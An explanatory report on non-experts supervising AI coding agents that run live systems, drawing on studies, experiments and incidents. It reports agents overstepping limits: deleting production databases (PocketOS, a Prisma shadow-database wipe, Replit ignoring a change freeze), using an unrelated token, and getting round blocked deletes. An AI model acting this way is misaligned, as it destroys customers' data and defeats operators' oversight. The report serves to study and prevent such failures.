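# Non-expert operators supervising AI agents that run production systems

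## Who the operators are and what they supervise

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands and calling other software. Founders and small teams without software training now use agents to build and run web applications. Running an application means putting new versions online, changing databases and managing servers. A production system is the live application, database and servers that customers depend on. A non-expert operator is a person who is responsible for a production system but cannot independently check the technical work on it.

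Many of these operators came to the work through vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI and judging the result by running it, without reading the code. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy introduced the term in February 2025 for programming in which you "forget that the code even exists" (quoted in Sarkar and Drosos, *Vibe coding*, 2025). He was describing how to write programs, which is different work from keeping them running for paying customers. Keeping them running makes up a growing share of what people ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do.

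### One day with a booking application

A hypothetical founder taught swimming for fifteen years and now sells a class-booking application to thirty swimming schools. She built it by describing it to an agent and has never read its code. Parents use it to book and pay for classes, and the schools use it to see who is coming.

In the morning one of the schools asks for a waiting list. She passes the request to the agent, which writes the code and runs it in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying changes before they reach customers. She clicks through the new screens, finds that they work and tells the agent to put them live. This step, called deployment, replaces the old version of the application with the new one on the servers that customers' phones and browsers connect to.

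The waiting list also requires a change to the database where the application stores its records of families, classes and payments, because the database has no place yet for a position in a queue. The agent therefore writes a migration, a scripted change to the database's structure, and prepares to run it on the live database. A mistake in the migration can be harder to undo than a mistake in the code. If the new code is faulty, the agent can usually restore the previous version within minutes, but if the migration deletes a column of payment records, restoring the old code will not recover them.

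The agent can reach the live database because the founder gave it a token some weeks ago. A token is a secret string that lets its holder act on a service, and its scope is the set of actions it permits. She copied this token from the hosting company's website into a settings file and does not remember choosing a scope. The token may well allow the agent to delete the database as well as change it.

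Before the migration runs, the coding tool shows her a permission prompt, a request to approve an action before the agent takes it. Such prompts are a common safeguard in coding agents. This one contains four lines of database commands that she does not understand. She approves it, as she has approved dozens like it without trouble.

At 3:50 p.m. a school calls to say that nobody can book. The founder tells the agent that the site is down. The agent reads the server's logs and finds that the new code opens a separate database connection for every visitor, so the after-school rush has used up all the connections the database allows. It rewrites the code to share connections, deploys the fix and restarts the server. Bookings resume after twenty-five minutes, and she goes back to answering email.

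She never had to think that day about her backup, a copy of the data kept apart from the live database for restoring lost records. She believes the hosting company makes one, but she does not know how old the latest copy is, whether the agent's token could delete it too, or whether anyone has ever tried to restore from it.

### Knowledge of the business, of code and of operations

This founder knows her business. She knows that parents book in the fifteen minutes after school, that siblings need classes at the same time, and that a school will forgive a missing feature sooner than a lost payment. The agent had none of this knowledge until she typed it in. The agent supplies most of the knowledge of how to write code, and she can check part of the result by using the application. Operating a live system also requires knowing who and what can reach the data, which copies of it exist, how to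 tell that something has broken, and how to get back to a working state. The agent may have plenty of this knowledge too, but she has to know enough to ask for it, and she cannot tell from using the application whether the agent applied it.

Real founders show a similar pattern. *The possibilities are vibe coded*, Curry's magazine piece for the financial company Mercury, profiles Sage Causie, a photographer with no technical background who launched a mood-board tool in October 2025 after an eight-hour overnight session. It also profiles Jessica Sophia Wong, who came from interior design and digital marketing and used ChatGPT and Claude Code to build a service that matches founders with investors. As precautions, Wong added two-factor authentication and kept the code where engineers could later take it over. She also said that the service did not currently process sensitive information. Her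 hardest lesson, which Curry calls operational, was that she had bought a laptop with too little memory. The profile does not cover backups or what the agents could access.

Operating knowledge is the kind most often missing, partly because founders ask agents for the features their customers request, and no customer requests a tested backup. Programmers have also mostly learned operations on the job, from outages and from colleagues who had lived through earlier ones, and a person working alone has no such colleagues. Supabase's *The State of Startups 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 founders and builders by a company that sells database hosting, found that 61% of respondents were solo founders and 56% used no observability tools, which record how a running system behaves and raise an alarm when something goes wrong. Since 78% of the founders surveyed described themselves as technical,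 the gap extends to people who can write code. Some of them may have too few users to need monitoring yet, so the 56% is a less reliable measure of missing knowledge than of missing tools.

Fawzy and colleagues coined the phrase "vulnerable developer class" in a synthesis of 518 practitioner accounts, to describe people who lack both coding and operating knowledge. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, applies it to people who can get an AI to produce a working application but cannot find its bugs, protect it from attack or restore it after a failure. The accounts show that such builders exist, but cannot be used to estimate their share of all builders because practitioners chose whether to write one.

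A lack of operating knowledge is also the hardest of the three gaps to notice. A founder who misunderstands her business gets no customers, and one whose code is wrong sees a button that does nothing. But a token with far too broad a scope works rather better in daily use than a narrow one, because the agent is never denied access. A backup that nobody can restore looks the same as a good one until data is lost. Stephen Hilt, a threat researcher at the security company TrendAI, told Curry that vibe coding introduces "errors of omission", in which nobody did anything wrong but nobody technical reviewed what the AI did.

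### How large the group is

No one has counted non-expert operators. The closest figures come from companies that sell to them, and these count people who use software-building tools or databases that agents create.

Vercel, a hosting company that also makes the application builder v0, published a report on vibe coding in 2025. Summarising it in *What you need to know about vibe coding*, Hermann and Messick put non-developers at about 63% of "users exploring vibe tools" and added that many users do not know how to secure what they create. Curry attributes the same 63% to v0's own users, who number more than four million. Vercel's wording is less specific and gives both v0 and Cursor, a code editor, as examples of vibe tools, so it is safer to apply the figure to vibe coding in general.

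The share is higher on Lovable, a platform that builds applications from a chat. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reported in June that 80% of the people building on the platform described their roles as non-technical, and that nearly two-thirds came from outside the technology industry. Over half of the respondents to its May 2026 survey said they were building a business. A founder or a designer may well know how to program, though, so a person's role is an imperfect guide to their skill. The Next Web also noted that the data came from Lovable's own platform and that nobody had independently audited it.

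In Supabase's survey, 22% of founders called themselves non-technical, compared with a large majority of Lovable's users. The populations differ, since Lovable counts everyone who builds on its platform, including people making an internal tool for their own office, while Supabase surveyed people in startups, 82% of whom used its database. Non-technical founders were the heaviest users of AI in Supabase's sample, and 54% of them said that AI had written more than three-quarters of their code.

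The figures for databases are more striking. At Neon, a database service that the data company Databricks bought in 2025, the share of databases created by AI agents rose from 0.1% in October 2023 to 80% in October 2025, according to Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026). Supabase's chief executive, Paul Copplestone, said in June 2026 that agents were deploying most databases on its platform, PYMNTS reported in *Supabase Raises $500 Million as AI Agents Spark Database Explosion*. *Supabase is acquiring Turso* (Copplestone, 2026) later put the total at more than one million new databases a week, and *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) put the agents' share of new databases at 60% by December. If both figures apply to the same weeks, agents create about 600,000 databases a week at Supabase.

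The 600,000 figure is not a count of new production systems or of non-expert operators. An agent that works for a senior engineer counts the same as one that works for a swimming teacher. The Neon figures also don't represent companies in general. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) notes that data from Databricks' customers cannot be projected statistically to all enterprises.

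Most of these databases also seem to be short-lived. Agents create them for an experiment and discard them afterwards. Pandis, Shamgunov and Xin wrote in *How agentic software development will change databases* that, for about half of the agent-built applications on Databricks' own service, the database did less than ten seconds of computing in its lifetime. *Your AI Agent Needs a Database. Give It One in Five Seconds*, from another database vendor, Prisma, describes databases that delete themselves after 24 hours unless someone claims them. Traffic at Lovable also suggests that most projects there are used little or only briefly. The Next Web reported that Lovable had more than 50 million projects and 720 million visits a month. That is about 14 visits a month for each project ever created, and a few popular applications probably account for a good part of those visits.

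Even fewer of these applications hold customer data. *The State of Vibe Coding 2025*, fmerian's forum summary of Vercel's report, lists user interfaces as 44% of what non-developers generate and full-stack applications, which include a server side, as only 20%. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) checked 8,695 vibe-coded web applications and found 984, about 11%, actively deployed. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with tools from Lovable and three other vendors, and about 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. The 1.3% figure is only a rough indication because it leaves out applications that keep customer records behind a working login.

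Even one percent of Lovable's projects would be half a million applications. A prototype can also become a production system without anyone deciding that it should. Pandis and his co-authors warn that developers cannot predict which of these small databases will suddenly take off. Prisma's temporary database becomes permanent when its owner opens a link. The swimming teacher's prototype became a production system on the day the first school entered real families' details, though her screen looked the same as the day before.

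### How experienced developers work with agents

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) observed 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of experience as they worked with agents for 45 minutes each, and surveyed 99 more. All 13 kept control of the design, the implementation or both. The 11 who were building something new either wrote the plan themselves or revised one that the agent had drafted. Nine of the 13, all working within their own field, reviewed every change the agent made. Survey respondents said they modified the agent's code about half the time.

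The cases most relevant to non-experts are the three developers who let the agent drive the implementation of an unfamiliar task. They did not always read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and the program's output sceptically. Two refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and one used a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs, to track down misbehaving code. One of the three also checked that each piece of the agent's plan could be tested. Where they lacked specific knowledge, these developers relied on general engineering knowledge, which the swimming teacher also lacks.

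Sarkar and Drosos reached a compatible result with a different method. They collected 35 videos of people vibe coding and analysed five of them closely, about eight and a half hours in all. They concluded that expertise was still necessary but had shifted towards giving the AI the right context, judging code quickly and deciding when to stop prompting and edit by hand. They had also planned to compare programmers with non-programmers, but dropped the comparison because none of their videos showed a user without programming expertise.

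Both studies are about writing software, and only five of the 13 observed developers were working on production software. Neither study set out to find how closely professionals supervise an agent that has access to a live database. Huang and colleagues also recruited their survey respondents from GitHub projects related to AI, so the sample leaned towards enthusiasts. Agents have become far more capable since 2025, and developers may read less of their output now than they did then.

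An experienced developer supervising an agent knows how to do the work by hand and can take over when the agent fails. The swimming teacher lacks that knowledge but has the same jobs: to instruct the agent, limit its access, approve its actions, notice damage and recover from it.

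## Telling the agent what to do

Suppose the swimming teacher types this request to her agent:

> Delete the old test bookings, they're confusing the schools.

She means the forty or so fake bookings she made while building the application. But swimming schools also hold tests, in which children swim for a badge, and parents book those through the same application. An agent that searches the database for "test" will find both kinds. It may have access to both the live database and the staging copy, and she has not said which one to use. "Old" could mean more than a month old or from before the launch. The agent can ask her about any of this, or pick the most likely reading and carry on.

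A complete version of the request gives the environment, the limits and the test of success:

> Work in the live database, swim-live. Delete the bookings that belong to Demo Pool, a fake school I made. Don't delete or change anything that belongs to another school, and don't alter the structure of the database. I expect about 40 bookings. If you find more than 50, or more than one Demo Pool, stop and ask me. When you finish, show me how many bookings each of the other schools had before and after. None of them should have lost any.

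Nearly all of this comes from her knowledge of the business. She knows that Demo Pool is fake and roughly how many bookings she gave it. The database's name and the line about its structure depend on knowing how the system runs, but she could get the name by asking the agent to list the databases it can reach and say which one customers use. She would find it harder to notice that the short version left anything out, because she saw only one meaning in it.

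### Expertise and success in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, published the largest study of how people direct a coding agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session's transcript and classified the kind of work, who made each decision, how expert the user seemed and whether the session succeeded.

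On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In the booking example, deciding to get rid of Demo Pool's bookings is a planning decision, and choosing the database command is an execution decision. Each prompt led to about ten agent actions on average.

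Over those seven months, the share of sessions devoted mainly to operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, also rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. People were therefore giving agents more work in which a wrong command can affect a running system.

Anthropic's model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely the user framed directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around. The model rated expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. By that standard, the swimming teacher might rate as an expert when she writes the long request about Demo Pool and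 as a novice an hour later when she asks for a migration.

Novices did much worse than everyone else on every measure. Anthropic calls a session a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and the transcript contained hard evidence of it. A session "hit trouble" if it showed clear signs of failure, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
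|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Abandoned after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation, so they do not simply reflect experts choosing different jobs. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so an operator may gain a good deal from a working knowledge of the task.

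Occupation made a much smaller difference. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. In sessions that produced code, the rates were 34% and 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. Anthropic concludes that knowing a domain well matters more than being able to write code, which is encouraging for a founder who knows her customers. However, people outside software jobs may still know how to program. Scientists were among the larger non-software groups, and many scientists write code.

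The measure of success has a more serious weakness for anyone running a live system. It is based entirely on transcripts, and the user's approval can count as evidence of success, as can passing tests and saved code changes. Anthropic did not observe what happened after the sessions. If the agent deletes the badge tests along with the fake bookings, reports that it has finished and gets the reply "perfect, thanks", the session can count as a success, even though the teacher discovers the mistake on Saturday when twenty children arrive for a test that is no longer in the system. Anthropic suspects that managers may score well partly because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

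This kind of error probably inflates novices' measured success most, since they are the least able to tell that a result is wrong, so the real gap between novices and experts could be wider than the measured one. Other errors would exaggerate the gap. A novice may never ask for tests, so a good session can end without hard evidence of success. A user who does ask for tests may get both a higher expertise rating and a transcript in which tests pass. The figures are better evidence of how well people steer a session than of the state they leave the system in.

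### Experiments with incomplete instructions

Experimenters can inspect the system after the agent has finished instead of relying on the user's satisfaction. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, did this for 69 routine operating tasks, such as rolling back a release, deleting an expired file or silencing an alert. They based each task on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. For every task they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, 2,208 in all, and kept the system the same.

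The versions of the instructions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether the work was on a contained system or on a shared or production one. Five combinations of coding agent and model carried out the instructions in isolated test environments, with permission prompts turned off. A program then compared each environment before and after the agent ran.

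The agents acted in 48% to 83% of runs, depending on the combination. In 55.8% to 67.8% of those runs, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. These failures made up 27% to 46% of all runs.

Naming the target precisely made the most difference. When the instruction identified a unique target, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", it did so in 8.6%. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the rate from 50.9% to 29.4%.

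The agents acted about as often when the work was on a production system (64.0% of runs) as when it was on a contained one (65.5%), and about as well. This comparison was cruder, with only two levels instead of four, but the pattern held for all five combinations. It suggests that telling the agent "be careful, this is the live system" would have done little to protect the children's badge tests, though specifying "the school named Demo Pool" could have saved them.

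How often an agent asks about a vague request depends a good deal on the product. Claude Code running Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 asked a clarifying question in 44.5% of runs, while the open-source tool OpenCode running DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7%. The same OpenAI model asked three times as often in Codex, OpenAI's own tool, as in OpenCode. A founder who picks a tool for its price or looks also unknowingly picks how often it will check with her.

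Agents exceeded the proper scope most often in the tasks closest to running a live application. They did so in 59.8% of runs involving deployment and traffic, and in 77.2% of runs involving infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. The highest rate for any other kind of work was 37.6%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared settings, where an agent that changes a traffic rule to fix one page can also alter the route to every other page.

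If naming the target helps, spelling out the limits should help too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the production credentials. The study tested Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands, and three of the four deleted the credentials.

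For 76 of their scenarios, the researchers wrote each instruction with and without a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. In Claude Code, removing the paragraph raised the share of runs in which the agent overstepped from 0.0% to 17.1% with the Chinese model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. But the researchers had picked these 76 scenarios by hand. In the larger set, where the wording and the folder contents also varied, the effect with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. A written scope seems to help, but an operator can't count on it helping much on a given job.

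The software around the model mattered more than the paragraph did. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. OpenHands still completed slightly more of its tasks than Claude Code did. These rates may be too high, because a human check of 50 runs found that about a quarter of the violations flagged by the automatic scoring were false alarms. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with 10,000 runs, found overstepping in 19.51% of harmless tasks, but its scenarios were designed to draw the behaviour out, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

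General rules of good conduct worked less well than a statement of scope. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 7,400 programming tasks from 115 real projects and counted 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were minor, such as leaving behind an unwanted test script. Others could do real damage, such as deleting unrelated files or changing the surrounding system, which one combination of agent and model did in 53% of the tasks that involved running or testing code.

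The researchers then added written rules to the prompt, including advice to inspect the relevant files before making changes. Average misbehaviour rose from 12.8% to 13.0% in one agent and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% in the other. When they also gave the agents narrower tools selected for each task, such as one that could edit only a single function, the averages fell to 6.1% and 12.3%, which were 52% and 32% lower than before either change. Some misbehaviour remained because the agents could still use their ordinary file editor and command line.

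Across the experiments, specific instructions worked better than cautionary ones. Identifying the exact target helped a great deal and stating the scope of a particular job helped somewhat, while general good advice and signs that the system was in production did little. None of the experiments had non-experts write the instructions, so they don't show whether non-experts would choose the more effective wording. They also used models well behind the current best, and newer models may guess less often.

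### The emptied Supabase database

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a Reddit user reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, wiped the database of a personal project within ten minutes on 28 July 2026. The user wrote of having "vibe coded this project" with earlier models that had never done such a thing. Nothing else is known about the user's technical skill.

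*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), published by the Russian security outlet SecurityLab, gives the fullest technical account of what happened. The user was reworking the site's comparison pages. They connected the agent directly to the live Supabase database and let it read the code, run commands and repair problems with the database's structure and content on its own.

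The project managed its database with Prisma, a tool that writes and runs migrations. A project accumulates a folder of migrations that should, if run in order on an empty database, reproduce the structure of the real one. Earlier versions of Prisma tested this by running all the migrations in a second, disposable database, called the shadow database, and examining the result, as Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains. Prisma could then compare that structure with the real database and work out what needed to change.

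A shadow database has to start empty, so Prisma wipes it at the start of each run. Normally Prisma creates the shadow database itself and deletes it afterwards. Some hosting companies do not allow this, so someone has to set up a spare database by hand and give Prisma its address. The documentation warns users never to enter the same address for the shadow database and the real one, because that might delete all their data.

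The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma treated the live database as disposable and cleared it. Prisma then rebuilt the structure from the project's outdated migrations folder. All 22 tables lost their contents. Two of them, which had held blog posts and API keys, disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. The losses included almost 130 records about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and the site's users and reviews.

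A few minutes later the agent stopped its usual progress reports to check for damage, then told the user that the database had been destroyed and took the blame. The user recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other copies.

Better instructions might not have prevented this loss. The command's name makes it sound like a harmless comparison, so an agent told to delete nothing could have treated it as allowed and run it. Only someone who already knew about shadow databases could have written the instruction that addresses the danger directly, "never use the live database as the shadow database". A non-expert could have written the broader instruction "do not connect to the live database", but this user had deliberately connected the agent to it. Antipov places much of the blame on that access, which had no restricted roles or manual confirmation.

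### How Prisma 8 removes the dangerous commands

Two days after the loss, Prisma publicly described a new version that has no shadow database. Madden (2026) mentions the incident in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* and argues, of such losses in general, "These catastrophic failures aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." Madden leads development of Prisma 8, and the tools he criticises include earlier versions of Prisma.

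Those versions had a command, `prisma migrate reset`, that wiped a database so that a developer could start again. Some even suggested it when the database got into a state they could not manage. The command asked for confirmation, but Madden argues that warnings do little to stop an agent. When a database tool blocks a destructive action, its error message often names the option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish without errors adds that option. Prisma had already changed later releases of the old design, first to stop offering resets and then to block the most destructive commands from any agent they detected until a human consented.

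Prisma 8 has no reset command. A developer describes the tables and fields the application needs in a file called the contract, and Prisma works out a migration by comparing the contract's old and new versions. It doesn't connect to any database to do this, so there is no spare database to wipe and no second address to enter incorrectly.

Each database also records the contract version it currently matches, and every migration declares the version it starts from. If the two differ, the migration does not run, which protects a live database from a migration planned for a different database. The `db update` command, meant for quick changes during development, stops when a change would destroy data and lists exactly what would be lost. An agent can no longer accept unlimited losses in advance, but it can still accept the listed ones, so a careless agent could delete a column or a table this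 way.

These changes would have prevented the accident of 28 July, but an agent with the live database's password could still connect without Prisma and run any command. Madden admits that no tool can prevent this. He says Prisma plans a service that will run migrations remotely on databases it hosts, so that neither the customer nor the agent needs the password.

Madden and Datta (2026) announced the redesign in *The Next Evolution of Prisma ORM* on 4 March, almost five months before the loss, and gave safer work with AI agents as one of its aims. By May, in *Prisma 8 Early Access*, Datta and Madden (2026) were offering developers a version to try and describing it as "safe to delegate to your agent". In *Is Prisma 8 Ready for Long-Lived Production Apps?*, published in September, Madden (2026) gave another reason for the redesign: the old engine had become so complex that his team could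 not keep up with bug reports.

Prisma's documentation classes version 8 as a release candidate, the stage before a final release, but new installations get version 8 unless the user chooses another. This default helps non-experts, who get the safer design without having to know that the older one was dangerous. It helps existing version 7 projects less, because they keep the shadow database until somebody upgrades them, and they are more likely to have customers.

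### What a non-expert can write, and what wording cannot fix

The most useful thing an operator can add to an instruction is the name of the school, the page, or the database as it appears on the hosting company's website. The name identifies the target, which a general warning about production cannot do. If she does not know the name, she can ask the agent to list everything that matches her description, without changing anything, and then choose from the list. She should also say whether she means the live system or the staging copy.

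She can describe the limits and the test of success in terms of her business. She cannot judge a migration by reading it, but she can tell the agent that no family may lose a booking and that Tuesday's register at one school must still show 14 children. She can then open the application and count them. If she tells the agent beforehand to expect about 40 bookings, it has a reason to stop when it finds 900. She can also tell it to ask whenever more than one thing fits her description, which may partly make up for a tool that rarely asks unprompted. Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, so she can write her permanent limits once.

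She can check for herself only what her screens show. She can confirm that Tuesday's register is intact, but if she asks whether the migration kept every payment record since 2024, the answer will probably come from the agent that ran the migration. She also cannot rule out a danger she has never heard of, as the shadow database showed.

An agent can also ignore a clear instruction. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building applications by chat, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses. His business experience is well documented, but it is less clear how much programming he knew. heise's *Artificial intelligence* recounts from his screenshots that his standing instructions prohibited any change without explicit permission and required the agent to show him every proposed change first. He had also declared a freeze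 on changes. The agent ran a database command anyway and afterwards acknowledged that it had broken his rule. Lemkin had clearly stated the right limit, but the agent still had the access to delete his data.

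## Deciding what the agent can reach

Instructions influence what an agent does, but its access limits the damage it can do. If the swimming teacher's agent holds a token that can delete the live database, one bad guess can wipe out every booking, however carefully she words her requests. If the token works only in staging, the same guess deletes only test data. Limiting access suits an operator who cannot judge technical work, because the limit holds whether or not she can predict what the agent will try.

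To set the limit, though, the operator has to know what each token gives access to and where the copies of her data are. In April 2026, the founder of a small software company learned he was wrong about both.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, hosted the company's database with Railway and used the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

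The fullest account comes from Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found mismatched login details. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

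The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send commands to the service. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and the API required no confirmation. The volume held the production database. Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its action. Crane and Railway both published the request itself, so that is not in doubt.

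The backups had disappeared along with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined in the previous three months had no account in the restored database, though the payment company Stripe was still billing them. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway had not told him whether it could recover anything.

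Railway restored the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team did so within 30 minutes after he contacted Crane, whose post had by then spread widely (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway described the recovery as complete. A short article, Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds*, mentions 46 minutes of lost data, which Railway's account does not confirm.

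### Two accounts of the token and the backups

Crane wrote that he had no idea a token made for domains could delete a database, and that Railway's screen for creating tokens gave no warning. He called every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it could do anything, and said customers could not limit one by action, environment or resource.

Abdelwahab, a member of Railway's staff, replied for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but that this one had account-wide access, the broadest kind. An August 2025 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* describes project tokens that work in only one environment, so Crane was wrong to say that customers could not limit a token to an environment.

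He was closer to the truth about actions. The tokens customers can create in Railway's dashboard differ in where they work, and Railway's *Public API* lists none that can edit domains but not delete volumes. An expert who picked the narrowest token for managing the production site's domains might still have left the agent able to delete the production database.

Abdelwahab also conceded that the screen did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Support threads show how customers end up with such tokens. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* (jjao), a customer whose token kept failing learned that the job needed an account-wide token, and replied, "I didn't realize there was a difference". The advice got the command working, but the customer also learned from it to fix an access error by granting broader permissions.

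Crane complained that Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both. Railway's documentation included a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and before the incident a customer, tlonny, had asked about this danger in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. In response to Crane's complaint, Abdelwahab said that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

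These accounts are compatible if Railway held copies that its customers could neither see nor restore themselves, but customers could hardly have planned around them. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong production volume with the same API command. In *Postgress volume lost*, that customer (antjanlaban, 2026) asked whether Railway had any snapshot, and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't show whether anybody checked the disaster backups. It also doesn't describe the customer's training, though somebody who sends API commands by hand probably has some.

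Railway then made several changes:

- Volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours. The dashboard already worked this way, but the older API command did not. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change on 1 May and gave the PocketOS deletion as the reason.
- The deletion of a volume's backups now waits as well, according to Abdelwahab.
- On 15 May Railway released point-in-time recovery for Postgres, the database software that many of its customers use. It lets a customer restore the database as it stood at a chosen moment, provided the customer switched it on beforehand.
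- In August Railway (2026) let customers cancel the deletion of a storage bucket, a place for keeping files, while that deletion was still pending.

Abdelwahab also wrote that Railway would reconsider how it presents the choice of token. In *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a thread started by document8n, a Railway employee told worried customers that the company was separating backups from volumes. The warning about wiping a volume is in *Backups*, an undated page of Railway's documentation.

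### Would more skill have helped?

Clauday's article describes Crane as a senior developer who read every line of code and kept separate keys for staging and production. Crane does not describe his training in his post, but he created tokens himself and wrote safety rules for the agent, so he was clearly not a beginner. He told Leib, "I thought we were protected."

Better programming skills would not obviously have changed the outcome. Crane needed to know two facts about one hosting company: what this token could access and where the backups were stored. A more suspicious administrator might have looked up both, or kept a copy elsewhere on principle.

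Alexey Grigorev's case is a better test because his skill is well documented. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explains that he began as a Java developer, founded the education community DataTalks.Club and teaches Terraform. On 26 February 2026, he lost the live system behind his courses in an accident involving Terraform while working with Claude Code.

Terraform creates and deletes servers, networks and databases from a written description. It records everything it has created in a state file, and its `destroy` command deletes everything listed there. The same command can delete an experiment or a company's entire production system, depending on which state file is in the folder.

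In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes how he added a second website to the Terraform set-up for the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two apart, but he overruled it. He was also on a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing system and began to build everything again.

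Grigorev noticed the problem because the plan listed about a hundred new items where he expected five or six. He had switched off permission prompts, so the agent had already started, but he stopped it. He told it to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him a list first. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of the old laptop's Terraform folder to the new laptop and told the agent about it. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the production one, and then proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the clean-up. Grigorev thought this sensible and let the agent run it.

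The command deleted the database, the servers and the network. It also deleted the nightly snapshots. Grigorev had not known that his hosting company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), removes them along with the database. AWS support found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, once he had bought a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. The restored copy contained two and a half years of student work, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

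Grigorev's expertise helped him. A novice would have had no reason to find a hundred new items suspicious, and he could rebuild his servers while AWS looked for the data. But it did not stop him from giving one agent the means to delete everything. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run `destroy`, because he knew exactly what that would do. When he delegated the steps, he lost sight of one of them, so his knowledge didn't help him when he needed it.

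The two cases show that skill is a poor substitute for limited access. They cannot show how often experts lose data compared with novices, especially since founders with an audience are more likely to publish their accidents. Grigorev concluded that blocking particular commands would not be enough. He described a report of an agent that, when its delete command was blocked, wrote a small program to do the same thing. In his view, an agent working on a serious system should have no way to reach the production database.

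### Separate environments and narrow tokens

Separating staging from production means giving each its own database and tokens. The agent at PocketOS was working in staging when it deleted the production database, so a separate copy of the application is not enough. Grigorev had also separated development from production, but one Terraform state file covered both.

A non-expert has to know that there are separate staging and live environments, and which one the agent's everyday token gives access to. She can check this with the same list of reachable databases that helps her name a target in an instruction. If the live database is on the list, the agent is not confined to staging. Its absence is weaker evidence that the agent is confined, because the agent may not have looked for other tokens on her computer.

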